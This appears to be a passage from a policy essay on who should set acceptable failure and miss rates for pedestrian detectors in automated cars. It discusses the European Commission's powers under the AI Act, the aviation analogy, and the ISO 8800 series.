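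Public authorities also have some control over European standards. The Commission decides what to request and whether to cite the result in the Official Journal, and member states and the European Parliament can formally object to a harmonised standard. Under the AI Act, the Commission can write common specifications if the standardisation bodies do not deliver suitable standards. The Commission can use these powers to reject an inadequate threshold, but only if somebody with enough expertise notices the problem.

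The critics are right about the accepted accident rate, but engineers have to translate it into requirements for a detector, as the defenders argue. In aviation, public authorities set limits on catastrophic failures and industry committees develop the methods, which shows that the two tasks can be separated. But a committee's technical choices can also affect who is protected. For example, a labelling rule that excludes mostly hidden pedestrians removes a child between parked cars from the result. Committees should therefore publish their reasons for such exclusions and estimate which road users they affect.

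The European Commission's figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour for automated cars is Europe's closest equivalent to aviation's limit, but it is not binding. If ISO later wants to include a miss rate in the 8800 series, its committee will have to find a public authority willing to set a firmer limit, or choose the acceptable death rate itself.
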